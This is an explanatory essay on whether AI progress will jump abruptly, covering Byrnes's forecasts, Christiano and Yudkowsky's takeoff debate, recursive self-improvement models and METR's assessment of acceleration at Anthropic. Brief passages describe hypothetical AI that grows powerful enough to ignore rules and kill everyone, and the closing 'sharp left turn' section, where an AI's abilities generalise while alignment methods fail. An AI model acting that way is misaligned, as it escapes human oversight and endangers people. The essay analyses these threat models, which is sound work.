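The agent he expects would resemble AlphaZero more than a chatbot. It would start from nothing and work its way up without imitating human text. His guesses about it are extreme:

- It will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years.
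- Training it to human level will take about a thousandth of the computing power that went into language models in 2022. GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so this means about 2 × 10²² operations. At a price that one of his readers quotes ($200,000 for 3 × 10²³), the bill would be about $13,000.
- Going from the first impressive version to superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two years on the calendar. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario based on language models, in which the same distance takes millions of person-years.

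Byrnes expects the last stretch to be short because of how the agent learns. A language model picks up a lot of human ability quickly by copying text, then has trouble going further. An agent that can't copy has to overcome most of the difficulty just to reach human level, and Byrnes thinks that whatever got it there will take it further with more training. Its early progress will also be easy to miss, because nobody will pay much attention to it until it does something language models can't. On a graph of the best available AI, it would therefore first appear near the top.

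AI Impacts replies that simple inventions evidently don't cause large jumps very often, since society has made many such inventions and large jumps are still rare. Anyone who thinks intelligence is simpler than all those inventions needs a reason. Deep learning may also already be the simple method, and only need more hardware and adjustment. Byrnes concedes that very profitable breakthroughs seldom go undiscovered for years, but offers some exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. The suitcase example is not very persuasive, because nobody was spending billions of dollars a year to improve suitcases.

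A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* makes a better objection. The commenter accepts that a new method may exist but expects a weaker version of it first. That version would use computing power inefficiently, so somebody would run it on a huge cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, and it would already automate big chunks of AI research. Developers would also combine it with language models. Language models have a simple core too, which the commenter thinks would fit in a 30-page guide, but they took many years of work to reach their current form. Even AlphaZero is a doubtful precedent for a jump, because the commenter estimates that going from skilled to strongly superhuman play at Go takes 30 to 300 times more computing power.

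Byrnes answers that a brain-like agent won't impress anyone until nearly all its parts are in place. Another commenter finds this hard to reconcile with evolution, which works by small improvements, so each part of the brain's method should have been useful when it appeared. A third replies with an analogy to the steam engine. Engineers developed it through a series of cruder engines that worked, but somebody who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in. This is a good answer if researchers build the new agent by copying the brain, but most AI researchers try things and keep whatever improves the score, which is closer to what evolution did.

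Byrnes also used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose answer might be simple, even though no one had found it despite a million-dollar prize. Alpöge and Claude's proof is very long even in its shortened form. Formal proofs are longer than informal ones, but this one doesn't look like a simple trick that everyone had missed.

The proof also counts against Byrnes's view that language models are research aids in the same class as search engines. A model that supplied large parts of that proof might well help to find a learning algorithm. Byrnes also says he doesn't much care who finds the algorithm, because what follows would be just as abrupt. But he expects superintelligence to arrive in a world much like today's. If finding the algorithm takes AI systems that can do research, the world will already have changed a great deal.

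### A threshold of generality

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong, defends a different reason to expect a jump:

1. Either a system can understand and use any new concept, or it can't. There is nothing in between.
2. A system that can't do this only recombines methods it already has.
3. A system that can do it is able to invent methods for any field.
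4. So when an AI completes this ability, its performance will leap in every field at about the same time.

The essay's analogy for the first premise is Turing-completeness. A machine is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. A machine that falls just short of this is far less capable, and no amount of extra memory can make up for it.

The essay illustrates what a system below the threshold can do with a hypothetical language model that is told "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asked for 3 + vulpnftj. The model answers 2, although its training data surely never used that word as a variable. The essay attributes this to a stored routine with a blank for the variable's name, and says the model also has more abstract routines for solving equations or doing mathematics in general. With enough of these routines, a model can seem to handle anything. General reasoning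 might not produce the leap instantly, because it might start with little computing power and the stored routines might often override it. But according to the essay, the leap would probably resemble grokking on a large scale, with the parts developing unnoticed and then suddenly working together.

One critic in the comments points out that even very simple systems can be Turing-complete, such as Rule 110, a row of black and white cells that change colour according to their neighbours. Ordinary computers have been Turing-complete for decades, and the benefits came gradually, as people wrote good programs for them. General reasoning may be similar, in which case AI crossed the threshold long ago and has been slowly accumulating useful knowledge ever since.

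The essay argues that the important threshold is the ability to plan with a concept as soon as one has it. If you had forgotten noughts and crosses and someone told you the rules, you could work out that the centre square is a good one before playing a game. On this view, an animal would have to try the squares and see what happened.

AI agents took a version of this test in 2026, and Astra solved nearly all the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its earlier reasoning. The essay's explanation for such cases is that a new game may be close to ones the model already knows. Results in mathematics are harder to explain this way. According to the essay, an AI that isn't generally intelligent "won't actually contribute novel results", but language models have now contributed to solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. Either those models are generally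 intelligent and became so without a leap in every field, or AI can produce new results without being generally intelligent. A defender of the essay could still say that people supplied the crucial ideas, which is at least partly true of the Riemann hypothesis.

Current systems are also much more general in some areas than in others. In the same year as the proofs, models failed most problems in obscure programming languages and designed no evaluations that METR found useful. We would expect this unevenness from a patchy stock of routines rather than an all-or-nothing property, and the patches keep growing without any visible threshold. According to the essay, enough routines would eventually amount to full general intelligence. Its only objection is that this may be a ruinously inefficient way to get there. Inefficient progress can still be gradual, so the threshold argument looks weaker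 than it did in 2023.

### The last missing part

AI abilities are uneven, and an AI may fail at a job because it lacks just one ability, most obviously lasting memory. If it is already better than people at everything else the job needs, adding that ability should take it from failing at the job to superhuman performance.

Suppose a task needs five abilities, and the agent succeeds only if all five work. If the chance that each one works is independent of the others, the chance of success is

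$$S = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5$$

With four abilities at 0.99 and memory at 0.2, the agent succeeds 19% of the time. Raising memory to 0.9 increases that to 86%. If the other four abilities were at 0.7, the same improvement would only raise success from 5% to 22%. So the better AI gets at the other abilities, the more it gains from improving the last one. Many jobs need lasting memory and would all benefit together, so this is a better argument for a general jump than a leap on one benchmark is.

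The same formula shows a gap in the argument. With the other four abilities fixed, success is 0.96 times the memory score, so it rises in proportion to memory. If memory improves at a steady pace from 0.2 to 0.9 over seven years, success rises steadily by just under 10 points a year. A jump would require memory itself to improve suddenly, or employers to ignore agents until the agents reach some level of reliability and then all hire them at once.

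AI Impacts also replies that new technology rarely has to replace a person all at once, because a person can supply the missing part. If she handles the memory with a reliability of 0.95, she and the agent together succeed 91% of the time, while the agent alone would succeed 19% of the time. When the agent's own memory later reaches a reliability of 0.9, it can do the job slightly less well without her, so the cost of the work may fall a lot without a jump in quality.

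Speed is an exception, as AI Impacts acknowledges. A computer may react much faster than a human driver, but its speed doesn't help while the human is steering. Similarly, if an agent finishes a report in five minutes and then waits an hour for someone to check it, the job takes 65 minutes. An agent that needed no checking would be 13 times as fast. Removing the last human step from a long process could therefore cause a jump in output, even if every ability had improved gradually.

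The clearest recent example of a missing part comes from ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled when OpenAI turned on two memory settings without changing the model. This fits the argument, since the model already had some ability that it couldn't use without better memory. But OpenAI's products already used both settings, so its customers saw no jump. Lasting memory could also reach customers without a jump, through notes that get a bit more useful with each release.

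Today's agents are also poor at both lasting learning and choosing worthwhile problems. If two of the five abilities start at 0.2, the agent succeeds 4% of the time. Fixing one raises that to 17%, and fixing both raises it to 79%. A breakthrough in memory could therefore bring only the first, smaller gain on any job that needs both abilities.

### Unused computing power

Developers have built huge data centres to train and run language models. If a better method needs far less computing power, the first developer to find it could immediately use all that hardware to build a much larger system or run a vast number of copies. A method that would produce a mediocre agent on a small machine might then produce something far beyond human level.

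*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* argues that there is an "agency overhang": language models already get much more training than a general intelligence would need. Once a training run produced even slight general reasoning, superintelligence might therefore follow within a few steps of the same run. Byrnes expects there to be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of agents that think as well and as fast as people. He estimates that the computing power used to train GPT-4 could train a thousand of these agents from scratch.

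AI Impacts doubts that spare hardware can cause a jump by itself. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines overnight, but on each one it replaces a player that was nearly as good. Hardware can therefore multiply a jump in software, but the software has to jump first. If adding hardware were a cheap way to get large gains, developers would already have done it.

This makes the argument depend on the missing algorithm, though the multiplication could still matter a lot. The critic estimates that a system like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times more computing power to go from skilled to strongly superhuman. If developers had to build that many new chips, people would have years to notice, but developers could simply reassign chips that were already running language models.

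The amount of slack depends on how efficient the new method is when it first works. The critic expects it to need perhaps 1,000 times more computing power than a human brain uses in a lifetime. If so, even a large data centre might only just be able to train one system, and progress would have to wait for better algorithms or more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given ability in current AI falls 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, a method that arrived a thousand times cheaper than its rivals would be three to four years ahead of them, a substantial jump by the standards of AI. This is only a rough guide, because the estimate covers the cost of running models rather than training them.

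### Christiano's case for continuous change

The best-known argument against a jump comes from Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, inherited the gradualist side of an old dispute from Robin Hanson, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts. The other side belongs to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Christiano's argument is short:

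1. Building a slightly worse version of something is easier than building the thing itself, so somebody usually does it first.
2. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would change the world almost as much.
3. So the world will already be changing very fast when incredibly intelligent AI arrives.

His "slow takeoff" is slow only compared with faster takeoffs. He expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. That four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, whereas an economy growing at 3% takes about 23 years to double.

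The argument depends on what investors would pay for. Christiano reasons that if it would pay to spend a certain sum on an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have paid to spend half as much on one that could merely transform it. AI Impacts gives the example of a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets go faster than 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the first such gun would be very expensive. There might be a jump in speed but not in value for money. Christiano likewise expects general reasoning to appear early, in a slow and expensive form, because designers would sacrifice a lot for something so useful.

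Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discuss the essay, and Yudkowsky objects to it almost line by line. He accepts that there is nearly always an earlier version, but argues that a precursor with 95% of the design often has almost none of the effect. For example, he asks which cryptocurrency, a year before Bitcoin, had nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

His nuclear example shows how this can happen. In a reactor, each neutron leads on average to *k* new ones. If a reactor starts with a million neutrons, after 10,000 rounds it has about 45 at *k* = 0.999 and about 22 billion at *k* = 1.001. The two reactors are almost identical, and both obey smooth equations. This disproves any general rule that similar designs have similar effects, but Christiano's first two premises only need to hold for AI. Yudkowsky also has to show that AI resembles a reactor more than it resembles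 most other technologies, and his main evidence for that is the gap between humans and chimpanzees.

Yudkowsky also objects that regulation would limit AI's effect on the economy. Building houses and letting people cross borders would already make the world much richer, but governments restrict both. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves very little time if approval takes months. He therefore expects growth to stay near its usual rate until an AI is powerful enough to ignore the rules, and then for everyone to die. He also expects the most dangerous system to be a research prototype, well ahead of anything on sale. The objection is a serious problem for Christiano's chosen measure, but less so for Christiano's claim about technology, since useful AI could come years before dangerous AI even if regulators kept most of it out of the economy.

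### Who predicted what

Yudkowsky and Christiano both expected AI to have visible precursors, so the existence of GPT-3 or Claude doesn't favour either of them. The lack of an economic boom doesn't either. As Yudkowsky predicted, world output isn't growing at anything close to 19% a year. But Christiano only said that the boom would come before incredibly powerful AI, so ordinary growth would refute him only if such an AI arrived first.

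A leap on a single test is consistent with both Yudkowsky's and Christiano's views. Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo as a break in the trend, and Christiano can accept such breaks as long as the overall usefulness of AI keeps rising smoothly.

Other evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports Christiano's view. Epoch AI's index rose at a fairly steady rate from 2024 until at least September 2026, and rival companies have kept overtaking one another by a few points. OpenAI was already using its agents in research when they failed most two-to-four-hour tasks, and their success rate has since doubled. In 2021 Yudkowsky challenged gradualists to describe an AI general enough to transform the economy but not to build a better AI. He also wrote that nobody had yet seen anything between shallow pattern-learning and human generality. Language-model agents now seem to fall between the two. They do useful work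 in many fields and help to prove famous theorems, but people still supply most of the main ideas behind their successors. They haven't transformed the economy yet, so they only partly meet his challenge.

Yudkowsky was right about prototypes in at least one important case. The OpenAI model that worked on the Navier–Stokes equations was internal and, by the company's account, more capable than anything it had on sale. He can also cite the June 2026 surge in disclosed software vulnerabilities as a sudden effect of gradual improvement.

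The evidence on Byrnes's view is mixed. He described existing human knowledge as a natural ceiling for language models, and the proofs of 2026 went beyond it in mathematics. But agents still need far more experience than people do and still don't learn anything lasting on the job, as he would expect of systems that lack the right algorithm. Steady progress by language models is little help in predicting when someone will find that algorithm.

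A more useful test would be what happens when researchers add pieces of a new learning method to existing models. Byrnes's critic expects such hybrids to work and to smooth the transition. Byrnes doubts it, because he thinks the cortex's algorithm is what matters and developers already use anything else in the brain that helps. If partial fixes for forgetting make language-model agents steadily better at learning on the job, a jump from that source becomes less likely. If those fixes keep failing while a small laboratory's agent starts to learn quickly from scratch, Byrnes's forecast will deserve much more weight, and by his own estimate there would be at most two years left to act on it.

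## Could agents that do AI research speed progress up abruptly?

Agents that help with AI research have probably sped it up already. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of AI. But a doubled pace isn't abrupt, and progress would become so only if each improvement sped up research enough to bring the next one sooner. In September, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues judged in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that the effect was still too weak for that.

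### From Good's machine to a growth model

The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identifies the key issue as how much more intelligence a machine gains by using the intelligence it has to improve itself. A smarter machine is better at finding improvements, but the remaining ones are harder to find.

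In current versions of the argument, the loop can start without an ultraintelligent machine, because agents that write code and run experiments can speed up research while people still direct it. Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, ask whether this could lead to a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps getting faster even if a company hires nobody and buys no more chips.

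The simplest model needs one equation. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured by how little computing power it needs to reach a given level of ability. Doubling *A* halves the computing power. The growth rate of *A* is

$$g = \frac{kR}{A^{b}}$$

*R* is research effort, *k* is a constant and *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If only people do the research, *R* stays the same unless the company hires more of them, and growth slows as *A* rises. If AI does the research, and its effort rises in proportion to *A*, then

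$$g \propto A^{1-b}$$

When *b* is 0.8, doubling *A* raises the growth rate by 15%, so each doubling takes 87% as long as the last. When *b* is 1.25, each takes 119% as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the total times are:

| Improvement in software | *b* = 0.8 | *b* = 1 | *b* = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold (5 doublings) | 23 months | 30 months | 44 months |
| About 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 35 months | 60 months | 148 months |
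| About 33,000-fold (15 doublings) | 41 months | 90 months | 395 months |

In the 0.8 column, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into 46 months. Real software would reach some limit before then. It would be hard to tell early on which column applied, since the difference between 23 and 30 months for the first five doublings is well within the uncertainty of any existing measurement.

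### Is *b* above or below 1?

When growth is steady, 1/*b* equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, which makes *b* exactly 1, on the border between speeding up and slowing down.

Other published growth rates would make *b* much higher or lower. The tripling of software quality comes from work by Anson Ho and colleagues in 2024 and covers only pretraining. In 2026, Ho estimated for Epoch AI that the whole training process was improving tenfold a year, which would put *b* at about 0.5. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that pretraining was improving 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones, which would put *b* at 1.2 and 2.7 respectively.

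In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) are more optimistic about the strength of this feedback loop. They argue that it could overcome diminishing returns if AI automates AI research. A later model by Davidson and Houlden also allows for a limit on how good software can get, and for diminishing returns to researchers working in parallel, since a thousand copies of an agent working for a day may achieve much less than one copy working for a thousand days.

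### Chips, experiments and code review

The model assumes that research effort keeps pace with software, and several shortages could prevent this. People are one of them. In mid-2026, human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Suppose people do a tenth of the work on a project and agents do the rest 12 times as fast as before. The whole project then goes

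$$\frac{1}{0.1 + 0.9/12} = 5.7$$

times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents could only make it ten times as fast, until they took over some of the remaining tenth.

The computing power needed for experiments is another constraint. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024, final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development, and experiments used the rest. Agents that think of ten times as many ideas still have to test them on the same chips. Better agents might choose their experiments more carefully, and more efficient software lets each experiment use less computing power, but nobody has a good estimate of how much this helps. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well extra research labour can substitute for computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

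Some software improvements also work only on a large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which ability is

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

where *T* is the computing power used for training. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles ability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer gets more chips. Better models do earn money to buy chips, which creates a second feedback loop, but a slower one. Local opposition can slow it further, and developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects for this reason in the first three months of 2026.

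Agents may also run out of improvements they can find. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples in an orchard. The robot picks an impressive number on its first day, but may have few left within reach on its second.

METR tested six AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contributors compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement would take a person about 16 hours and cost $2,500, so $10,000 should pay for roughly 4%. Each AI model could spend up to $10,000, starting from a record that people had already heavily optimised, and the models made only small contributions. METR warns that its estimate for human work is very uncertain, and the models Anthropic now uses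 internally are newer than the six tested.

### Fifteen per cent per point

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the whole loop, using the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure ability. Their calculation runs as follows:

1. Doubling the quality of the software adds about 4.5 points to a model's score.
2. If *b* is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double research effort. This means that each point has to raise effort by about 15%.
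3. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster at all.
4. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point.

At 9%, doubling software quality raises research effort by only about half. If nothing else grew, progress would gradually slow, with each doubling taking about 35% longer than the one before.

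The fourfold figure is probably too high, and gains in engineering don't translate fully into research, so the true number for this period may be well below 9%. But an average over 16 points would hide any recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is getting stronger, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. METR employs two of the nine authors, including Cunningham, and supported the project financially.

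They also think that a loop might improve only some abilities. It is easy to check whether an algorithm has improved, so agents could get very good at optimising algorithms without getting much better at work that is harder to check. Progress would then speed up in software, games and mathematics while most of the economy changed little. This narrower progress could still lead to general intelligence if the agents discovered something like a learning method that needs much less data, the kind of breakthrough Byrnes expects.

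### Claude's marks for Claude

Companies have published several measures of how much research their agents do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index for this in September 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its work records for July and sorted them into categories, with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of the work AI did.

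The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of it fully autonomously.

Claude graded its own contribution, which is awkward. The scale can also make gradual progress look sudden. By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. If many tasks were near the top of AL3, a modest improvement could have moved them all to AL4 within a few months. A company whose AI leads a quarter of the work also isn't necessarily making progress a quarter faster, because the remaining work may limit the pace.

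OpenAI claims to have built an automated "research intern". Willison (2026) reproduces a chart from OpenAI's September report in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. This shows that researchers find the agents useful, or at least that the company lets them spend freely. Spending doesn't measure results, though, and in October OpenAI's agents were still failing most research tasks that would take a person several hours.

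### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment is the best evidence so far on whether this activity has made AI improve faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the design. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. These staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

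The main measurement tracks scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, including scores for its unreleased models. Since October 2025, these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but it wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

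METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the current acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of it, and that other factors probably contributed to its start in late 2025. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

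Nobody outside Anthropic can check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to verify, but says that publishing the details would show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His reason is a good one, but withholding the details also helps Anthropic compete. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind that important conclusion.

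### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees told METR that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These figures come from informal polls and interviews. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions, and noted that people struggle to estimate their own productivity accurately.

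Even if the reports were accurate, their implications for the pace of research would be unclear. Anthropic had estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed with Mythos Preview, which implies a gain of roughly 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses instead that researchers working five times as fast would be enough. A twelvefold gain alongside a doubled pace falls between these two estimates. It would fit Redwood's guess if employees exaggerated their gains by a factor of two or three, which is easy to believe.

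A doubling of productivity between the two models in the polls would meet the 15% threshold if the newer model scored no more than 4.5 points above the older one. Anthropic's best public score rose by 11.5 points between June and November. If the two models were that far apart, a doubling works out to about 6% per point, and the loop was still too weak to sustain itself.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

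Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that meeting it requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause.

In August, Anthropic wrote in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on what it expects from future models. The day before the filing,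 Anthropic had written that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, probably hadn't met the threshold by itself.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, which gave it a reason to appear to be progressing quickly. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was also calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and evidence of acceleration supports his case. But the company had understated the figure in August, and it was now declaring that it had reached a danger level defined in its own policy, so the claim doesn't look like simple boasting.

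Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the removed evidence, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the line. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The doubling doesn't establish that the acceleration will compound, because Anthropic's computing power kept growing throughout, even if no faster than before, and a self-sustaining loop has to keep accelerating without such growth. METR's finding is therefore compatible with the weaker loop that Cunningham and colleagues estimated, though it makes their 9% look more likely to be out of date.

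### When a faster pace becomes a jump

Even a strong loop would be a change in the rate of progress and not strictly a discontinuity. But the public sees only the models that companies release. If progress runs at *m* times its old pace for *t* years between releases, the next model will be

$$(m - 1)\,t$$

years ahead of the old trend. At twice the old pace, with six months between releases, that is a jump of half a year. A ten-year jump in the same six months would require progress at 21 times the old pace.

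Secrecy can also hide a change in pace. thezvi notes that one can argue from Anthropic's public models alone that capabilities stepped up once, at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. Progress looks like a lasting acceleration when the unreleased models are included.

For anyone who has to respond to AI, a fast enough acceleration is no different from a jump once progress outpaces the response. In the table's column for *b* = 0.8, the last five doublings together take less than six months, which is less than the first doubling took alone. If a government noticed the problem after ten doublings and needed a year to pass a law, the formula would reach infinity about two weeks before the law took effect. A shortage of chips or data would slow real progress before then, though possibly not until AI systems had become far more capable than the ones lawmakers had in mind.

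## What do human evolution and economic history suggest about sudden change?

Human achievement increased very suddenly by the standards of evolution. The most likely reason is that people began to build on what earlier generations had learned. Language models already start with that knowledge. Economic growth has accelerated greatly twice, first with farming and then with industry. These cases make a third acceleration more plausible, but they are poor guides to when it might come or how fast it would be.

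### Three times the neurons

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated six or seven million years ago, a little over 1% of the time since animals became common in the fossil record. Humans have since been to the Moon, while chimpanzees crack nuts with stones. Yudkowsky and others argue from this to AI roughly as follows:

1. People have achieved vastly more than any other ape.
2. They did so after a very short stretch of evolution, with a brain that differs mainly in size.
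3. So somewhere near the human level, a modest improvement in a mind brought an enormous gain in what it could do.
4. AI developers may come upon the same steep stretch.

A review, *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain*, gives the human brain 86 billion neurons and about as many other cells, which is what one would expect of a primate brain that size. A chimpanzee has an estimated 28 billion neurons, about a third as many. Biologists used to credit the human brain with 100 billion neurons and ten times as many supporting cells, which made it look like an exception among mammals (Herculano-Houzel, 2009, *The Human Brain in Numbers*). Herculano-Houzel's own counts made it look much less exceptional.

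These counts are evidence against humans having a new kind of brain, at least in composition. They don't show whether the wiring changed, or whether the extra neurons are why people can build rockets. An African elephant has more neurons than a human, around 250 billion, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which is best known for controlling movement.

If brain size is the main difference, increasing it seems to bring steep returns. As another reason to think so, AI Impacts mentions that brain size is somewhat correlated with intelligence among people, and that fairly small differences in intelligence seem to go with large differences in some abilities, such as coming up with new theories in physics.

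AI developers have tripled the size of their systems many times. Even GPT-3's tenfold increase in parameters left it on the existing trend for predicting text. Parameters aren't neurons, but if tripling a system's size were enough for a leap like the one from apes to humans, one of these increases should probably have produced it.

### What was evolution selecting for?

Natural selection favoured surviving, getting on with others and raising children, not science or industry. AI Impacts doubts that early humans were disproportionately better than other apes at the things selection favoured. If that doubt is right, the human leap was not a leap in the abilities that evolution was improving. A designer who had aimed at human-style success from the start could have built something with a chimpanzee-sized brain and recognisably human, though somewhat worse, abilities.

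Population figures support this. In the roughly two million years before farming, the number of humans and their ancestors grew from about 10,000 to 4 million, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008). That is one doubling every 250,000 years. People 20,000 years ago had brains as large as ours, but there were not very many of them.

Christiano makes a related argument that selection for the relevant kind of intelligence was weak until recently, so what looks like a jump on a graph of all evolution looks smooth on a graph that starts when the selection did. AI developers, by contrast, have always tried to make their systems useful, so he doesn't expect a similar shift.

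There is a hint that this selection strengthened, though nobody knows when. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) cites figures showing that the largest brain size relative to body size has doubled about every 50 million years since animals became common. At that rate, tripling takes about 80 million years, but our ancestors' brains tripled in about three million. The comparison is rough because a single line of animals can change much faster than the maximum across all animals.

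Christiano's contrast with AI is less well supported. Developers may always have wanted useful systems, but they have changed what they train those systems to do. The shift from mostly predicting text towards reinforcement learning probably helped speed up progress in 2024. So changing the training target can speed up AI progress, though the effect of this change was far smaller than the leap from apes to humans.

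### Knowledge that outlives its discoverer

If people had modern brains for tens of thousands of years before they made rapid progress, something besides brains must explain that progress. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the cause was culture. Most animals learn a great deal in their lives, but nearly all of that knowledge is lost when they die, while humans pass some of theirs on to the next generation.

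He illustrates the difference with rough numbers. Suppose a brain makes two small adjustments a second for 20 years, or about 1.2 billion in a generation. In the same time, natural selection adjusts the species' genes once. If only one ten-thousandth of what people learn outlives them, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. The calculation treats one adjustment to a brain as worth one generation of selection, which nobody has measured. But even if this overstates culture's speed by a factor of a thousand, culture would still advance about 100 times as fast as genes.

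Other animals have culture too. Songbirds learn songs from their elders, and chimpanzees learn to crack nuts by watching. A simple model shows why this needn't lead anywhere. Let each generation discover one unit of knowledge and pass on a share *r* of everything it knows. The total then settles at

$$K = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

Knowledge levels off at 2 units when *r* is 0.5, at 10 when *r* is 0.9, and at 100 when *r* is 0.99. If nothing is lost, it grows forever. So even if the brain improved gradually throughout, a slightly better memory or a slightly richer language could produce a huge gain in knowledge after a long period of little apparent change.

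The anthropologist Joseph Henrich emphasises in *The Secret of Our Success* that people rely on much of this knowledge without anyone understanding it. In parts of the Amazon, people spend days scraping, washing and boiling bitter manioc, which removes the cyanide. They don't need to know about the cyanide as long as they copy their elders faithfully. A clever person who skipped the steps that seemed pointless would slowly poison her family.

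A language model absorbs part of accumulated human culture in pretraining, before it has done anything useful. AI has therefore already had its first big gain from culture, which makes a sudden jump like the one humans had less likely.

### The sharp left turn

In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, gave the opposing view its best-known name, the "sharp left turn". He means a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields, while the methods that kept it behaving as intended stop working. The argument for the sudden gain in ability is that evolution selected people for making tools, finding food and managing their neighbours, yet the minds it produced could also do orbital mechanics. On this view, good reasoning carries over because every field concerns the same world, so a mind that reasons well enough can teach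 itself nearly anything without waiting for the slow process that built it. In AI that process is training, and a model that could improve by its own thinking would outpace it.

The role of culture in human abilities doesn't refute this argument. Chimpanzees raised in human homes are surrounded by human culture but absorb very little of it. Something about the human brain must have made people able to use culture, and it evolved quickly.

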